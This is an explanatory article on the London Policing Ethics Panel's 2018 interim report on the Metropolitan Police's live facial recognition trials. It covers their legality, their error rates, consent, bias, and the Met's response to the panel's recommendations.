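# The London Policing Ethics Panel's 2018 interim report on live facial recognition

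## What were the Met's trials, and why was an ethics panel asked to examine them?

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a list of faces the police are looking for. The Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), London's main police force, ran ten trial deployments between August 2016 and February 2019, using real crowds and a list of real people. In July 2018, after the fifth trial, the London Policing Ethics Panel published an interim report on the trials. The panel is an independent body that advises the Mayor of London on the ethics of policing. The panel found the legal basis of the trials unclear and wanted the Met to explain itself to Londoners before testing the technology on them again.

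### How live facial recognition works

For each deployment, the Met set up its own cameras, usually two, on poles or on a van. According to Fussey and Murray (2019), *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, a University of Essex study of the later deployments, the cameras streamed video to a computer. Software picked out each face and turned it into a digital signature, a set of numbers representing the shape and position of its features. It then compared that signature with those of the faces on the watchlist, a set of police images that officers had put together for that deployment. If two signatures were close enough, the system raised an alert.

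The alert appeared on a screen in a control room, and sometimes also on handheld devices that officers carried in the street. It showed the camera image next to the watchlist image so that an officer could compare the faces. According to the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel delivers recommendations for use of facial recognition* (2018), the press release that accompanied the interim report, officers first checked each apparent match, and considered whether to speak to the person only if they found it credible. *Ethical issues arising from the police use of live facial recognition technology* (2019), by the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, a government advisory body, likewise describes officers verifying or overriding the alert, then deciding what to do on the ground. If officers stopped someone, they checked the person's identity.

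The software produces a likelihood that two faces match, and somebody has to choose how high that likelihood must be before the system raises an alert. The system can make two kinds of error. A false alert (also called a false positive) is an alert for someone who is not the person on the watchlist. A missed match occurs when a person on the watchlist walks past and the system does not raise an alert. A stricter setting will generally produce fewer false alerts and more missed matches. False alerts are easier to count because each one leaves a record, whereas testers can identify a missed match only if they know that a particular person was in the crowd. For its technical evaluation, the Met added a few volunteers to the deployments that the Essex researchers observed, but nearly everyone else who walked past was an ordinary member of the public.

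The Met stated its legal grounds for the trials in its Legal Mandate of 23 July 2018. According to that document, as cited by Fussey and Murray, the system immediately discarded signatures that matched nobody, and the force kept matches for 30 days. The Met had told the BBC much the same in May, as The Washington Times (2018) reported.

The Mayor of London's release was less precise, referring to "the recording", which the Met kept for 30 days during a technical assessment and then deleted. This could mean video of everyone who walked by, but the phrase directly follows a description of apparent matches, so City Hall may well have meant only the alerts. The Met's two statements concern faces and signatures, and leave open whether the force also kept the raw footage for a time. But they make clear that a person the software wrongly flagged stayed on file for a month, whether or not an officer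 approached them.

### The deployments up to June 2018

City Hall named four deployments in its July release: the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and 2017, the Remembrance Sunday ceremony at the Cenotaph in November 2017, and Stratford in June 2018. Fussey and Murray list a fifth, on 13 and 14 June 2018, when the Met took the system to the docks at the Port of Hull, about 150 miles north of London, to help Humberside Police. City Hall may have left out Hull because it is outside London, but the deployment was part of the same series of trials.

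Most of what the public knew about the first three came from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which had sent freedom of information requests to the police and watched part of one deployment, and which published the details in *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018). At the 2016 Carnival, on 28 and 29 August, the Met said it was looking for wanted offenders, people whose bail conditions barred them from attending, and "known criminals", but the system identified nobody.

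The force tried again on 27 and 28 August 2017, with a watchlist of 528 people. The Carnival is the largest African-Caribbean event in the country, and Big Brother Watch and a dozen other rights and race equality groups had written to the Met beforehand to object. They got no reply before the event, but after they protested, the Met let observers from three organisations briefly watch the system in use. In five to ten minutes they saw two false alerts, both of which matched a woman in the crowd to a man on the list. The system produced one correct alert over the whole weekend, but the watchlist was out of date and the police stopped someone they no longer wanted.

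The Cenotaph deployment, on 12 November 2017, had a different purpose. Its watchlist held 42 "fixated individuals", people known to contact public figures repeatedly, many of them with serious mental illness. None was wanted for arrest, and according to Big Brother Watch none was barred from attending. The system correctly identified one of them. Officers later gave the group conflicting accounts, saying in one that they had removed the person from the event and in another that they had stayed with the person during the service. In March 2018 the Home Office minister Baroness Williams told a parliamentary committee that police used watchlists of people who were wanted or were barred from an event, but on Big Brother Watch's account the people on the Cenotaph list were neither.

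The Met held its Stratford trial on 28 June 2018, outside the Westfield shopping centre in east London. The crowd consisted of shoppers and commuters, and there was no festival or ceremony to explain a heavy police presence. By then the Met's aim had also become quite broad. Its Legal Mandate, written a few weeks later, gives the purpose as finding out in which situations LFR could be "a viable and effective policing tactic".

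### Who could decide what

The Met had the authority to decide whether and where to run a trial. Police forces in England and Wales have operational independence, so the elected officials who oversee them may set priorities and demand explanations but may not direct how officers do their work. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) oversees the Met. It receives the force's funding and holds its head, the Commissioner, to account. MayorWatch, a news site on London government, describes the Mayor's role as "strategic oversight". Big Brother Watch quotes the government's position that deploying facial recognition was an operational decision for the police.

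The panel had even less power, since it could investigate, publish and recommend but could not forbid anything. Boris Johnson had set it up as Mayor in 2014, under the barrister Lord Carlile, to look at the ethics of police decisions "beyond what is required by law", according to the Mayor of London's *New policing ethics panel launches to examine key issues of concern* (2014). It could take commissions or choose its own topics, and surveillance technology was on its first list of subjects. Its first inquiry was into how police should use water cannon, but Johnson had already agreed to support the Met's request to buy them, and the Home Secretary would decide whether they could be used at all.

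Sadiq Khan, Johnson's successor, announced a new chair and new members in March 2018. The chair was Dr Suzanne Shale, an independent ethics consultant known for helping health care organisations respond properly when they have harmed patients. The Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel to consider use of facial recognition technologies* (2018) introduces three others:

- Deborah Bowman, professor of bioethics and clinical ethics at St George's, University of London
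- Priya Singh, an executive director with a background in medical and legal services and in risk
- Leif Wenar, who held the chair of philosophy and law at King's College London and had sat on Carlile's panel

City Hall described none of the panel's four members as a biometrics engineer or a former police officer. Three had worked in or around medicine, which has long-established rules for experiments on people.

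### How the review began

Pressure on the Mayor came first from the London Assembly, the elected body of 25 members that scrutinises him. At a hearing on Londoners' data held by its GLA Oversight Committee in September 2017, the then chief executive of Big Brother Watch raised the Met's use of facial recognition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mayor Urged to Halt "Intrusive" Met Facial Recognition Trials* quotes at length the letter that the committee's chair, Len Duvall, afterwards sent to Khan. Duvall complained that the Met had run trials at the Carnival with hardly any public engagement, and that "simply putting out press releases is not enough". He saw a strong case for halting the trials until either the government or MOPAC had drawn up a legal framework. He also asked Khan to press the government for its long-delayed strategy on biometrics, the measurement of bodily features to identify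 people.

The date of this demand is uncertain. The London Assembly's *Statement from Len Duvall AM on facial recognition technology* (2018), issued on 9 March, dates the committee's request for a suspension to February 2018. But Big Brother Watch's *Our recommendations to TfL and concerns about Facial Recognition* (2017) describes a letter from the committee to the Mayor on the same subjects, dated 16 November 2017. Either the committee wrote twice or the Assembly's date is wrong. In either case, the Mayor had known of the committee's worries for months before he replied.

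Duvall based his case on policing by consent, a British doctrine about the source of police authority. The Home Office's *Definition of policing by consent* (2012) traces it to the instructions issued to every new Met officer from 1829, and explains it as power that rests on the common consent of the public, as opposed to the power of the state. This consent is collective, so no individual can withdraw it to escape the police or the law, and the doctrine doesn't require each passer-by to agree to a scan. Duvall argued that the police risked losing general public support if they brought in an intrusive technology without public debate or clear legal rules, and that people can hardly support something they've never heard of.

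Khan replied on 5 March 2018 and let the trials continue. He told the committee that the ethics panel would examine the technology and that the Met was working on a strategy for engaging the public. Biometric Update's *London Policing Ethics Panel to review use of facial recognition* reports that he also said the force would set up a governance board to oversee the technology's development. His deputy for policing, Sophie Linden, would keep working with the Met during the trials. Duvall called the referral "good news", though it fell well short of the halt his committee had asked for.

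City Hall announced the review publicly on 16 March, as part of a wider look at digital policing and alongside a second inquiry into how the Met set priorities while its budget shrank. When the interim report came out four months later, on 20 July, City Hall described it as the result of a six-month investigation. That implies a start in January 2018, so the panel had probably begun work before the Mayor told the committee about the review, unless City Hall rounded the figure up.

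### Big Brother Watch's 98 per cent

On 15 May 2018, while the panel was at work, Big Brother Watch launched a report in Parliament and called on public authorities to stop using the technology. The MP David Lammy and a coalition of rights and race equality groups backed the call. Big Brother Watch claimed in the report that more than 98 per cent of the Met system's matches had "wrongly" identified innocent people.

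The Met had disclosed 102 false alerts and 2 correct ones, so 98 per cent of the alerts were false. That figure is a share of alerts, not of all the faces scanned. Big Brother Watch's *"Dangerous and inaccurate" police facial recognition exposed* (2018) attributes 95 of the false alerts to the 2017 Carnival.

The difference is large because almost nobody in a crowd is on the watchlist. To use invented numbers, if 50,000 people walk past, ten of them are on the list, and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, it will raise about 50 false alerts and at most ten correct ones. More than 80 per cent of its alerts will be wrong, even though it will have correctly ignored 99.9 per cent of the people who aren't on the list. Big Brother Watch had no count of faces scanned, so nobody could calculate the share of innocent passers-by that the Met's software wrongly flagged. The 98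 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often the software missed people who were on the list.

The underlying count looks sound. Fussey and Murray later gave a total of 150 alerts for all ten deployments, 46 of them in the six they studied, which leaves the same 104 for the first four. Big Brother Watch published before the Hull deployment, so either Hull produced no alerts or the two sources counted differently. The share of alerts that were correct is the right figure for some purposes, such as for an officer judging how likely a new alert is to be correct. By May 2018 that share was about one in fifty, and the trials had led to no arrests.

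The Met told the BBC that it did not count these as false positives, because officers made further checks after an alert. Those checks did catch most of the errors on one day of the 2017 Carnival. Police told Big Brother Watch that the system raised around 35 false alerts that day and that officers stopped "around five" of the people concerned. The people they stopped had to prove that they were not the person the system had matched them with.

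The group also argued that scanning every face in a crowd was a disproportionate intrusion on privacy and that no law provided for it. The policing minister, Nick Hurd, had told Parliament in September 2017 that no legislation regulated the use of CCTV with facial recognition. The group objected that nobody had tested the Met's software, NeoFace Watch, made by the Japanese company NEC, for differences in accuracy between ethnic groups, and that officers had declined to record the ethnicity of the people it flagged. Without those records, outsiders could not check whether false alerts fell more heavily on black Londoners at the trials, two of which the Met had chosen to hold at the Carnival. According to the group, the Met was planning seven more deployments that year. Two of them, at Hull and Stratford, went ahead before the panel had reported.

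## What ethical problems did the panel find in the trials?

In a statement the Mayor of London published alongside the report, the panel's chair, Suzanne Shale, asked how citizens come to be involved in testing a powerful new technology and what part they play in deciding whether the police adopt it. Her concern was with the trials, and she called the technology "potentially of value for policing". The panel did not go as far as Big Brother Watch, which wanted public authorities to stop using LFR altogether.

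This section takes the panel's views on legality, oversight, bias and public support from City Hall's summary. The panel's argument about testing is from page 9 of the interim report, which Fussey and Murray quote at length.

### The law and the regulators

The panel found that the legal basis and regulation of LFR were unclear, and noted that there was no national commissioner or framework for it.

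City Hall did not set out the legal analysis behind these conclusions, but there was a clear gap in the law. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 set rules for two kinds of biometric data, DNA and fingerprints. Those rules do not cover faces or voices, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2019). The Met therefore had to rely on more general sources of law, none of which expressly authorised LFR.

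Under human rights law, police can intrude on people's privacy only if the legal basis is clear enough for people to foresee how it will be applied. No statute set out who could be on the watchlists used at the Carnival and the Cenotaph. The Met therefore had wide discretion, as shown by its Cenotaph list, which included nobody wanted for arrest.

Oversight was just as patchy. The Met's documents and website named three bodies that monitored and regulated its use of LFR: the Information Commissioner's Office, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Biometrics Commissioner. When Fussey and Murray approached them, the Biometrics Commissioner's office said that LFR was outside its statutory remit. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Tony Porter, had a code of practice that covered facial recognition, but he could not penalise a force for breaking it. The Information Commissioner enforces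 data protection law, which allows the police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, but Porter remarked that not everything is a matter of data protection. No regulator was clearly responsible for deciding whether a trial should go ahead or how the police should run it, so the Met's evaluation team had to work out policy as well as test the software.

In June 2018, weeks before the panel reported, the government missed a chance to fill the gap when the Home Office published its long-delayed biometrics strategy without proposing legislation. The strategy did propose a group to provide oversight and advice, as Porter noted on his blog in *Release of Biometric Strategy* (2018). The Biometrics Commissioner, Paul Wiles, called the failure to propose legislation "short sighted at best" when the police were already trialling new biometrics.

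The panel complained that the law was unclear, but ministers did not accept that there was a problem. In March 2019 Baroness Williams told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the police were operating within their powers, under a framework of general principles that included data protection. Even if she was right, that would not fully answer the panel's complaint, because a force can act lawfully under rules that the public has little hope of working out.

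### Testing on the public

The panel argued (p. 9) that if a main purpose of the trials was to find out how well the software could pick out people on a watchlist in a crowd, the Met could in principle have tested this in simulated conditions. It could have used people who had agreed to take part and still obtained baseline figures for false alerts and missed matches.

The panel wrote that the Met could have better justified a need to test LFR on real streets if it had first exhausted the options for testing and refining the technology in "simulated natural conditions". The Met had not told the public that it had done so. The panel accepted that the trials had produced knowledge that seemed valuable, but thought they had also caused "some public disquiet".

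This is an argument about proportionality, the requirement that an intrusion on rights be no greater than its legitimate purpose justifies, although the quoted passage does not use the word. If a less intrusive method would serve the purpose just as well, the more intrusive one is hard to defend. Much depends on the trials' purpose. If the Met was trying to catch wanted people, arrests would count in the trials' favour, though there had been none by May 2018. If it was trying to measure error rates, arrests were irrelevant, and the Met needed to ask whether it could measure those rates another way.

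The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group set out similar requirements in its 2019 briefing. It wanted the police to use LFR only where less invasive techniques were unavailable, and to interfere as little as possible with people behaving lawfully. The benefits also had to be great enough to justify the loss of liberty and privacy.

The panel's case for testing with volunteers is strong for missed matches, because testers can know when a volunteer has walked past. False alerts are harder to study with volunteers. If the software wrongly flags one face in a thousand, 300 volunteers walking past once will probably produce no false alerts, and sending the same 300 past every day mostly tests the same faces again. A crowd of strangers gives a better estimate of the false alert rate, but testers can scan a crowd without sending officers to stop anyone in it.

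The German federal police were doing roughly this at the time. They ran a pilot at Berlin's Südkreuz station from August 2017 to July 2018, according to the Bundestag's paper on the results, *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018). An earlier Bundestag paper describes how the police recruited 300 volunteers with vouchers and prize draws. The volunteers apparently had to carry radio chips that registered them whenever they entered the station. Jungle World, a German weekly, reported that each volunteer received a 25-euro voucher and that the three whom the system recorded most often received larger prizes.

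The testers used the volunteers' photographs instead of a police watchlist. The chips showed which volunteers had entered the station, so the testers could check whether the software had missed any of them. If the software mistook a passenger for a volunteer, the police had no reason to stop that passenger, because they weren't looking for the volunteer.

Berlin still fell short of what the panel had described. Using a volunteer watchlist protected the public from being stopped by mistake, but the cameras still scanned ordinary passengers who walked through the area. A sign marked the area, but most of the people Jungle World spoke to had not noticed it. When the pilot began, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Maja Smoltczyk, issued a press release, *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung* (2017), which warned of serious risks to individuals and society.

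Wiles made a case for public trials in his annual report, published in 2018, which Fussey and Murray quote. There was good evidence on how well software matched faces in controlled settings, such as passport checks at airports, but little on how it performed in much harder conditions. He thought trials could be justified if the police designed them carefully to fill this gap, published the results and had outsiders review them.

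The panel could have agreed with all of this. It never ruled out public trials, but it wanted the Met to show that it had tried simulation first. The Met gave Fussey and Murray no documents explaining why it had decided to trial LFR, why it had chosen live deployments from the outset, or how these would meet its research objectives. They began work only after the fourth deployment and could not examine the original decision in detail, so someone at the Met may have considered simulation and rejected it. A private decision would not have answered the panel's objection, though, which was that the Met hadn't made its case to the public. Wiles himself told MPs in March 2019 that the Met's trials could at first have been accused of being "slightly haphazard", though they improved once the force brought in outside help.

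The Met eventually tried a version of what the panel had suggested. In April 2019, after the ten public deployments, it ran a test with a watchlist made up only of volunteers. Members of its evaluation team told Fussey and Murray that the test had offered limited lessons for policing, because findings from such an artificial setting were difficult to apply to operations. The team members had an interest in defending the earlier method, but their point is plausible. A volunteer has no reason to turn back at the sight of the police, and such a test shows little about what happens when officers try to find and stop a wanted person in a moving crowd.

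However, the panel had said that simulation could supply error rates, while the evaluators were talking about operational lessons, so the panel's argument largely holds for error rates. If the Met needed live trials to learn about police work, it had not planned them well for that purpose. Fussey and Murray found that its method concentrated on technical performance, and they saw no clear research plan for finding out whether LFR was useful to the police. The Met would probably have had to run trials on the street at some point to learn whether the technology helped officers, but it started with them and left the volunteer watchlist until last.

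### Experiment or police operation?

The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group criticised the trials further. Its policy sponsor asked it in May 2018 to consider police use of facial recognition, according to *Ethical principles to guide police facial recognition trials*, a government news story. The group heard from the Met and South Wales Police, which had also run trials, and from regulators, academics and campaigners.

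The panel had treated the trials as tests and asked whether they needed to involve the public. The group questioned whether they were tests at all, asking "were they police operations or experiments?" It argued that when a machine-learning algorithm learns from the new faces it encounters in a public place, any trial could also be an operation, and operations are still partly trials.

This may not describe the Met's system very well. The group did not report that the software was learning from the crowds, and according to the Met it immediately discarded the signatures of people who matched nobody. A simpler reason for the confusion was that the Met put real suspects on its watchlists and sent officers to stop people. Anyone the system wrongly flagged could have to deal with the police while supposedly taking part in a test. Fussey and Murray thought "trial" was the wrong word for this and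 used "test deployments" instead.

Some of the regulators were confused too. Porter told Fussey and Murray that he had never been entirely clear about the scope of the pilots, even though he had sat on a biometrics board. He believed people had come to see them as a policing operation that kept growing, and that this had undermined trust in the organisations involved. Wiles thought the police and scientists meant different things by "trial". The police tended to see a trial as a step before operational use, whereas he expected it to end in an evidence-based decision about whether to go ahead at all.

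The panel also seems to have worried that limited trials would lead to unlimited adoption. Leslie (2020), in *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, lists this danger among the subjects of the panel's interim report. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group recommended that, until there was legislation, police trials should meet the usual standards for experiments, including ethical design. For experiments on people, those standards normally include consent.

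### Two kinds of consent

Researchers seek consent from each person individually. They explain what they are doing, and the person can refuse or withdraw without being penalised. Policing by consent, the doctrine Duvall had relied on, refers instead to the public's collective consent.

On page 9, the panel had in mind research consent, which volunteers give when they agree to be tested. City Hall's summary instead emphasises public support, which the panel thought would make the trials more effective. The Met could build that support by publishing information, consulting people and explaining its plans, but this would not mean that a particular shopper in Stratford had agreed to have her face scanned.

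The difference between research and policing matters most when somebody avoids the cameras. In research, as Fussey and Murray point out, this person is exercising a right not to take part, or protecting their privacy. To a police officer, the same behaviour may look suspicious. If officers act on that suspicion, they penalise people for refusing to take part, and those who do walk past the cameras cannot be said to have consented freely. The panel tried to remove the penalty by asking the Met to tell Londoners that declining a scan would not be grounds for suspicion.

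Declining to be scanned would still be difficult in practice. The Met regarded LFR as overt surveillance and considered the consent of those affected fundamental to such surveillance, and it used signs, leaflets and uniformed officers to inform people. At the deployments that Fussey and Murray observed, people could nearly always read a sign without coming within range of the cameras. The information was clear about where and when the Met was using LFR, but less clear about why it was doing so and whom it was looking for. People had very little time to decide whether to avoid the cameras. At some sites they could do so by crossing the street, but at one the detour took an extra 18 minutes.

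Better signs and shorter detours would have made it easier for the public to avoid a scan, but also for people on the watchlist. People wanted by the police have the strongest reason to refuse, so a trial that gave everyone a real choice would miss many of the people it was meant to find. Without that choice, though, the trial would fail as research with consent. The Met could have avoided this dilemma by using volunteers, at least while it was measuring accuracy.

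### Bias in the software and in its use

Live facial recognition can be unfair because the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Developers train it on a large set of labelled photographs. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group warned that if women or people from ethnic minorities are under-represented in that set, the bias will carry over into police use.

The police can also introduce bias through where they put the cameras, whom they put on the watchlist and how they respond to alerts. As *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out, the choice of location can affect marginalised communities disproportionately even if the technology is unbiased. If the Met's software made mistakes equally often with everyone, many of the people it wrongly flagged at the Notting Hill Carnival would still be black,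 because many of the people it scanned there were black.

The composition of the watchlist can make this worse. Fussey and Murray cite tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which false matches were more common between people from the same demographic group. If a watchlist consists mostly of young black men, the system is therefore more likely to wrongly flag other young black men.

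The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group warned that officers may begin to act on the system's alerts without checking them properly if it is usually right, and may start to ignore them and miss correct matches if it is usually wrong.

City Hall's summary mentions bias only in connection with the choice of sites. The panel wanted the Met to select them so as to "minimise perceptions of bias against certain communities". This is not an accusation that the Met picked the Carnival because of who attends it. It fits the panel's concern with public support, since people who believe the police have singled them out are unlikely to trust a trial, whatever the real reason for its location. But minimising perceptions of bias is a weak standard, because the Met could do so by explaining its choices better while continuing to scan some communities far more than others.

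The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group set a stricter standard. It said that the police should not disproportionately target certain events without a compelling justification, and that an independent body should oversee how they draw up watchlists. By that standard, the Met would have had to justify taking live facial recognition to the Carnival two years running.

Leslie lists inaccurate identification and the creation of watchlists among the subjects the panel covered, but City Hall reported no finding on whether the software worked less well for some groups. Ten months later, in its final report, the panel insisted that the police show LFR would not introduce gender or racial bias, according to Biometric Update's *Ethics panel sets criteria for London police use of live facial recognition*. In July 2018 the panel would have had little evidence for judging bias, since officers had declined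 to record the ethnicity of the people the system flagged.

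## What did the panel ask for, and how did the Met and City Hall respond?

City Hall's summary of the interim report contains seven recommendations. The panel may have made more, since City Hall introduced most of the list with "This includes". The panel attached conditions to two of the seven and offered the other five as advice.

| What the panel asked the Met to do | Problem it addressed | Force |
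|---|---|---|
| Publish its view on the legality of LFR | The legal basis was unclear | Precondition: before any further trials |
| Continue working closely with the relevant commissioners | No national commissioner or framework covered LFR | Advice |
| Make information about trials quick and easy to find on its website | Londoners knew little about the trials | Advice |
| Tell Londoners what questions the trials would address and why the public had to take part | The Met had not justified testing on the public | Advice |
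| Choose sites that minimise perceptions of bias | People might think the police had singled out their community | Advice |
| Say that declining to be scanned would not be grounds for suspicion | Refusing could carry a penalty | Advice |
| Set out how it would decide where and when to use LFR, and how it would engage Londoners | The public had no clear part in decisions about adopting LFR | Condition of continuing with trials |

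None of the panel's seven recommendations was to stop the trials or to test the software on volunteers first. The panel had argued for simulation, but City Hall summarised this as a request for the Met to explain why it needed to involve the public, so the Met could continue as before if it had a good explanation.

The Met had to publish its legal view before the next trial, but the panel set no date for the plan on future use, so the Met could arguably have held another trial while still writing that plan. Shale's own statement was stricter. She said the panel's key recommendations "should be addressed before any further trials are carried out". A force might claim to have "addressed" a recommendation by starting work on it, but she plainly wanted the Met to deal with all the key recommendations before another trial.

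### The first responses

Sophie Linden, the deputy mayor for policing, told Londoners that City Hall believed in policing by consent and had to keep their full support and trust. She described the recommendations as measures to "improve communications" about how and why the Met used LFR. She said City Hall would oversee this work and make sure the Met carried it out.

Her description fits the recommendations about the website, the purpose of the trials and people who declined a scan. It leaves out the law, which was the subject of the panel's only explicit precondition. MayorWatch nevertheless reported that City Hall had endorsed the call for the Met to explain, before holding more trials, why it thought LFR was legal. That reading was generous, because Linden promised to see the measures through but did not say that the next trial should wait for them.

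Commander Ivan Balhatchet, replying for the Met, welcomed the findings and said that the force had already implemented some of the recommendations. It would implement the rest by the end of July "as we continue to trial the technology". Shale, however, wanted the work done before the next trial. City Hall published both statements in the same press release and did not comment on the difference.

Balhatchet also acknowledged that there was "no specific legal framework" for LFR. He was not conceding that the trials were unlawful, because the police do many things that no statute specifically mentions, but it meant the Met had to show that more general law was enough. Parliament had still not passed a specific law by February 2026, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, a report by a member of the London Assembly (Garbett, 2026).

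### The week of the next trial

The Met used LFR again at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford on 26 July 2018, with 306 people on the watchlist. This was six days after City Hall published the panel's report and five days before Balhatchet's own deadline.

The force had already done some of the work. Fussey and Murray found that it had apparently created a web page about the trials on 15 July, before the panel's report came out. Balhatchet said the Met had engaged extensively with the panel during the writing of the report, so officers probably knew roughly what the panel would recommend.

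*Live Facial Recognition, (LFR) MPS Legal Mandate* (Galopin and Nelson, 2018), dated 23 July, set out the Met's legal view. Detective Superintendent Bernie Galopin, the operational lead for LFR, wrote it with Detective Inspector Nigel Nelson. The data protection impact assessment, *Metropolitan Police Service Privacy Impact Assessment* (Nelson, 2018), followed on 25 July. In such an assessment, an organisation describes the risks its use of personal data creates and how it will reduce them.

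Going by these dates, the Met satisfied the panel's precondition with three days to spare. But these are the dates on which the officers created the documents, and the public may not have been able to read them straight away. Galopin and Nelson wrote that the Met would share the mandate with the public, which suggests that it had not yet done so. They also wrote that the Met had shared the data protection assessment with the Information Commissioner's Office "on 28th July 2018", five days after the date on the mandate's cover and two days after the Stratford deployment. Either that date is a mistake or somebody revised the text after the trial. The footer on each page has yet another date, 13 July.

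The sign-off on the data protection assessment is also odd, because it came well before Nelson created the version for the July deployment. The only dated signature block is from 12 June, and Galopin and Nelson wrote that Balhatchet and the Met's data protection officer had last verified the assessment on 14 June. The mandate required a review before every deployment, and officers may have carried one out without recording it in the assessment.

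Even if the Met published everything on time, Londoners had at most three days to examine its legal case for using live facial recognition, which it had been doing for nearly two years. Fussey and Murray report that the Met had earlier refused a freedom of information request for its privacy assessment of the Cenotaph deployment, saying it was revising the document and would publish it in the second quarter of 2018. They could not find it online.

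### The Met's legal case

Galopin and Nelson started from the common law, the law built up through judges' decisions. They said the police can act in any manner "not contrary to law" when carrying out their core duties of protecting life and property, preserving order, preventing offences and bringing offenders to justice. They also cited the Data Protection Act 2018, the Human Rights Act 1998, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 and the Freedom of Information Act 2000.

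The Human Rights Act protects private life, so they had to argue that scanning people was necessary and proportionate. They mainly argued that LFR was less intrusive than the usual ways of finding a wanted person, such as visiting the addresses of family and associates, and would save police time and money. They wrote that the usual methods had "proved to be inadequate". They considered the trials necessary because the Met needed to evaluate LFR as a policing tactic.

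Fussey and Murray found this legal basis inadequate. The Met could cite no express authority for LFR, so it had to claim that some of these sources authorised it by implication, and most gave that claim little support. The Human Rights Act requires the police to have a legal basis for intruding on privacy but doesn't supply one. The Data Protection Act regulates how they handle personal data, and the Freedom of Information Act lets the public ask for documents. The section of the Protection of Freedoms Act that the Met cited requires the police to take account of a code of practice on surveillance cameras, so it mainly governs how they use cameras they are already entitled to use.

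That left the common law as the main legal basis. The police duties it describes are so broad that they could justify almost any method of catching criminals, and people cannot easily tell from them when the police will scan a crowd or whom they will look for. Fussey and Murray cited *S and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about retaining DNA and fingerprints, in which the European Court of Human Rights remarked that the aim of preventing or detecting crime "is worded in rather general terms". They also cited *Catt* (2015), in which the UK Supreme Court accepted that the common law lets the police obtain and store information, but said that it does "not authorise intrusive methods" of obtaining it.

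Much therefore depends on whether scanning a crowd is intrusive. In the data protection assessment, Nelson wrote that LFR operations were not "intrusive" or "covert" under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. He was right, but the Act defines intrusive surveillance narrowly, as covert surveillance of homes and private vehicles, and a method outside that definition can still intrude on people's privacy. Fussey and Murray thought the Met had used the label to treat LFR as benign and had then failed to analyse it properly.

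The comparison with home visits has the same weakness. A home visit does not involve processing the faces of thousands of people whom nobody suspects, even if a wanted man may well prefer a camera in the street to a police officer at his mother's door. Galopin and Nelson briefly discussed bystanders, relying on the immediate deletion of unmatched data and on officers' checks. Those safeguards limit the harm, but Fussey and Murray regarded the initial scan itself as an interference with privacy, and the Met had not justified it. They contrasted the Met with Greater Manchester Police, which ended its involvement with LFR at a shopping centre. The group the police might have hoped to identify there was minuscule compared with the number of people scanned.

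Publishing clear rules could have fixed some of this. In *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court took a code of practice published online into account when it decided whether people could foresee how a surveillance law would apply to them. Publishing the rules, as the panel asked, could have helped the Met legally as well as politically. But the Met's two documents differ on whom it was looking for. Galopin and Nelson based their case for proportionality on people wanted by the police and the criminal justice system. Two days later, Nelson's list also included people who might harm themselves or others, and people who were vulnerable or missing. "Wanted" was also unclear. It could cover someone the police only wanted to question, and the documents set no minimum seriousness for the offence.

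Fussey and Murray were also troubled that the Met had held five deployments before the mandate's date. They could not tell whether the mandate replaced an earlier version. They thought that if the Met had identified no legal basis before July 2018, those deployments were likely to have been arbitrary interferences with people's rights. Galopin and Nelson mention privacy assessments for the first three trials, so the Met had at least considered data protection early on.

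They concluded that it was "highly possible" a court would find the trials unlawful, a cautious verdict that was about as strong as the precedents supported. No court had ruled on police use of LFR when they wrote. Some of the cases they cited concerned covert surveillance or records that the police had kept for years, whereas the Met was scanning people openly and deleting most of the data at once. Their strongest criticism is that the rules were vague, a problem the Met could have fixed without waiting for Parliament. In April 2026, judges rejected a challenge to the Met's later LFR policy, as New Law Journal reported.

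### Progress on the other recommendations

The web page made information somewhat easier to find. Fussey and Murray believed that the officers had built it in good faith, and noted that no law required the Met to publish its data protection assessments. But the Met did not keep key features of the page up to date, and the Information Commissioner's Office told Fussey and Murray that the page did not always keep up with deployments. The assessment was already out of date when the Met published it, because it mentioned the deployments at the Carnival and the Cenotaph but not those at Hull and Stratford in June.

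The Met was less forthcoming about why the public had to take part. Galopin and Nelson said the trials would show how effective, efficient and practical LFR was, but they did not explain why the Met couldn't have used volunteers to answer some of those questions, as the panel had suggested.

They did say that the Met chose places with particular crime problems, such as knife crime or gang activity, or public events with risks to manage. This explains the choice of sites but does little to reduce perceptions of bias, since people in an area with a reputation for gangs may already feel that the police single them out. The assessment also did not give the reasons for choosing Stratford. Nelson referred readers to an intelligence case in a separate operational document. However, the Met did not take LFR back to the Carnival in August 2018, and its remaining trials were in Soho and Romford.

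Neither document includes the assurance that declining a scan would not arouse suspicion, though the Met may have given it in a leaflet or press release. Nelson wrote that the Met did not rely on consent to process people's data, because people could withdraw consent and because asking for it would defeat the purpose. He described signs reading "Police Operation - Cameras in Use", which would not tell passers-by that the cameras were recognising faces. For the July deployment, he promised prominent signs on the approach to the cameras, outside the area they covered, so people would have a chance to turn back.

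The Met had more evidence of working with the commissioners. Galopin and Nelson wrote that it had consulted the Biometrics Commissioner throughout the trials, and they reproduced twelve principles he had drawn up. The Met had also assessed itself against the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's code. It had last updated this assessment in November 2017, although the mandate called for a review before each deployment.

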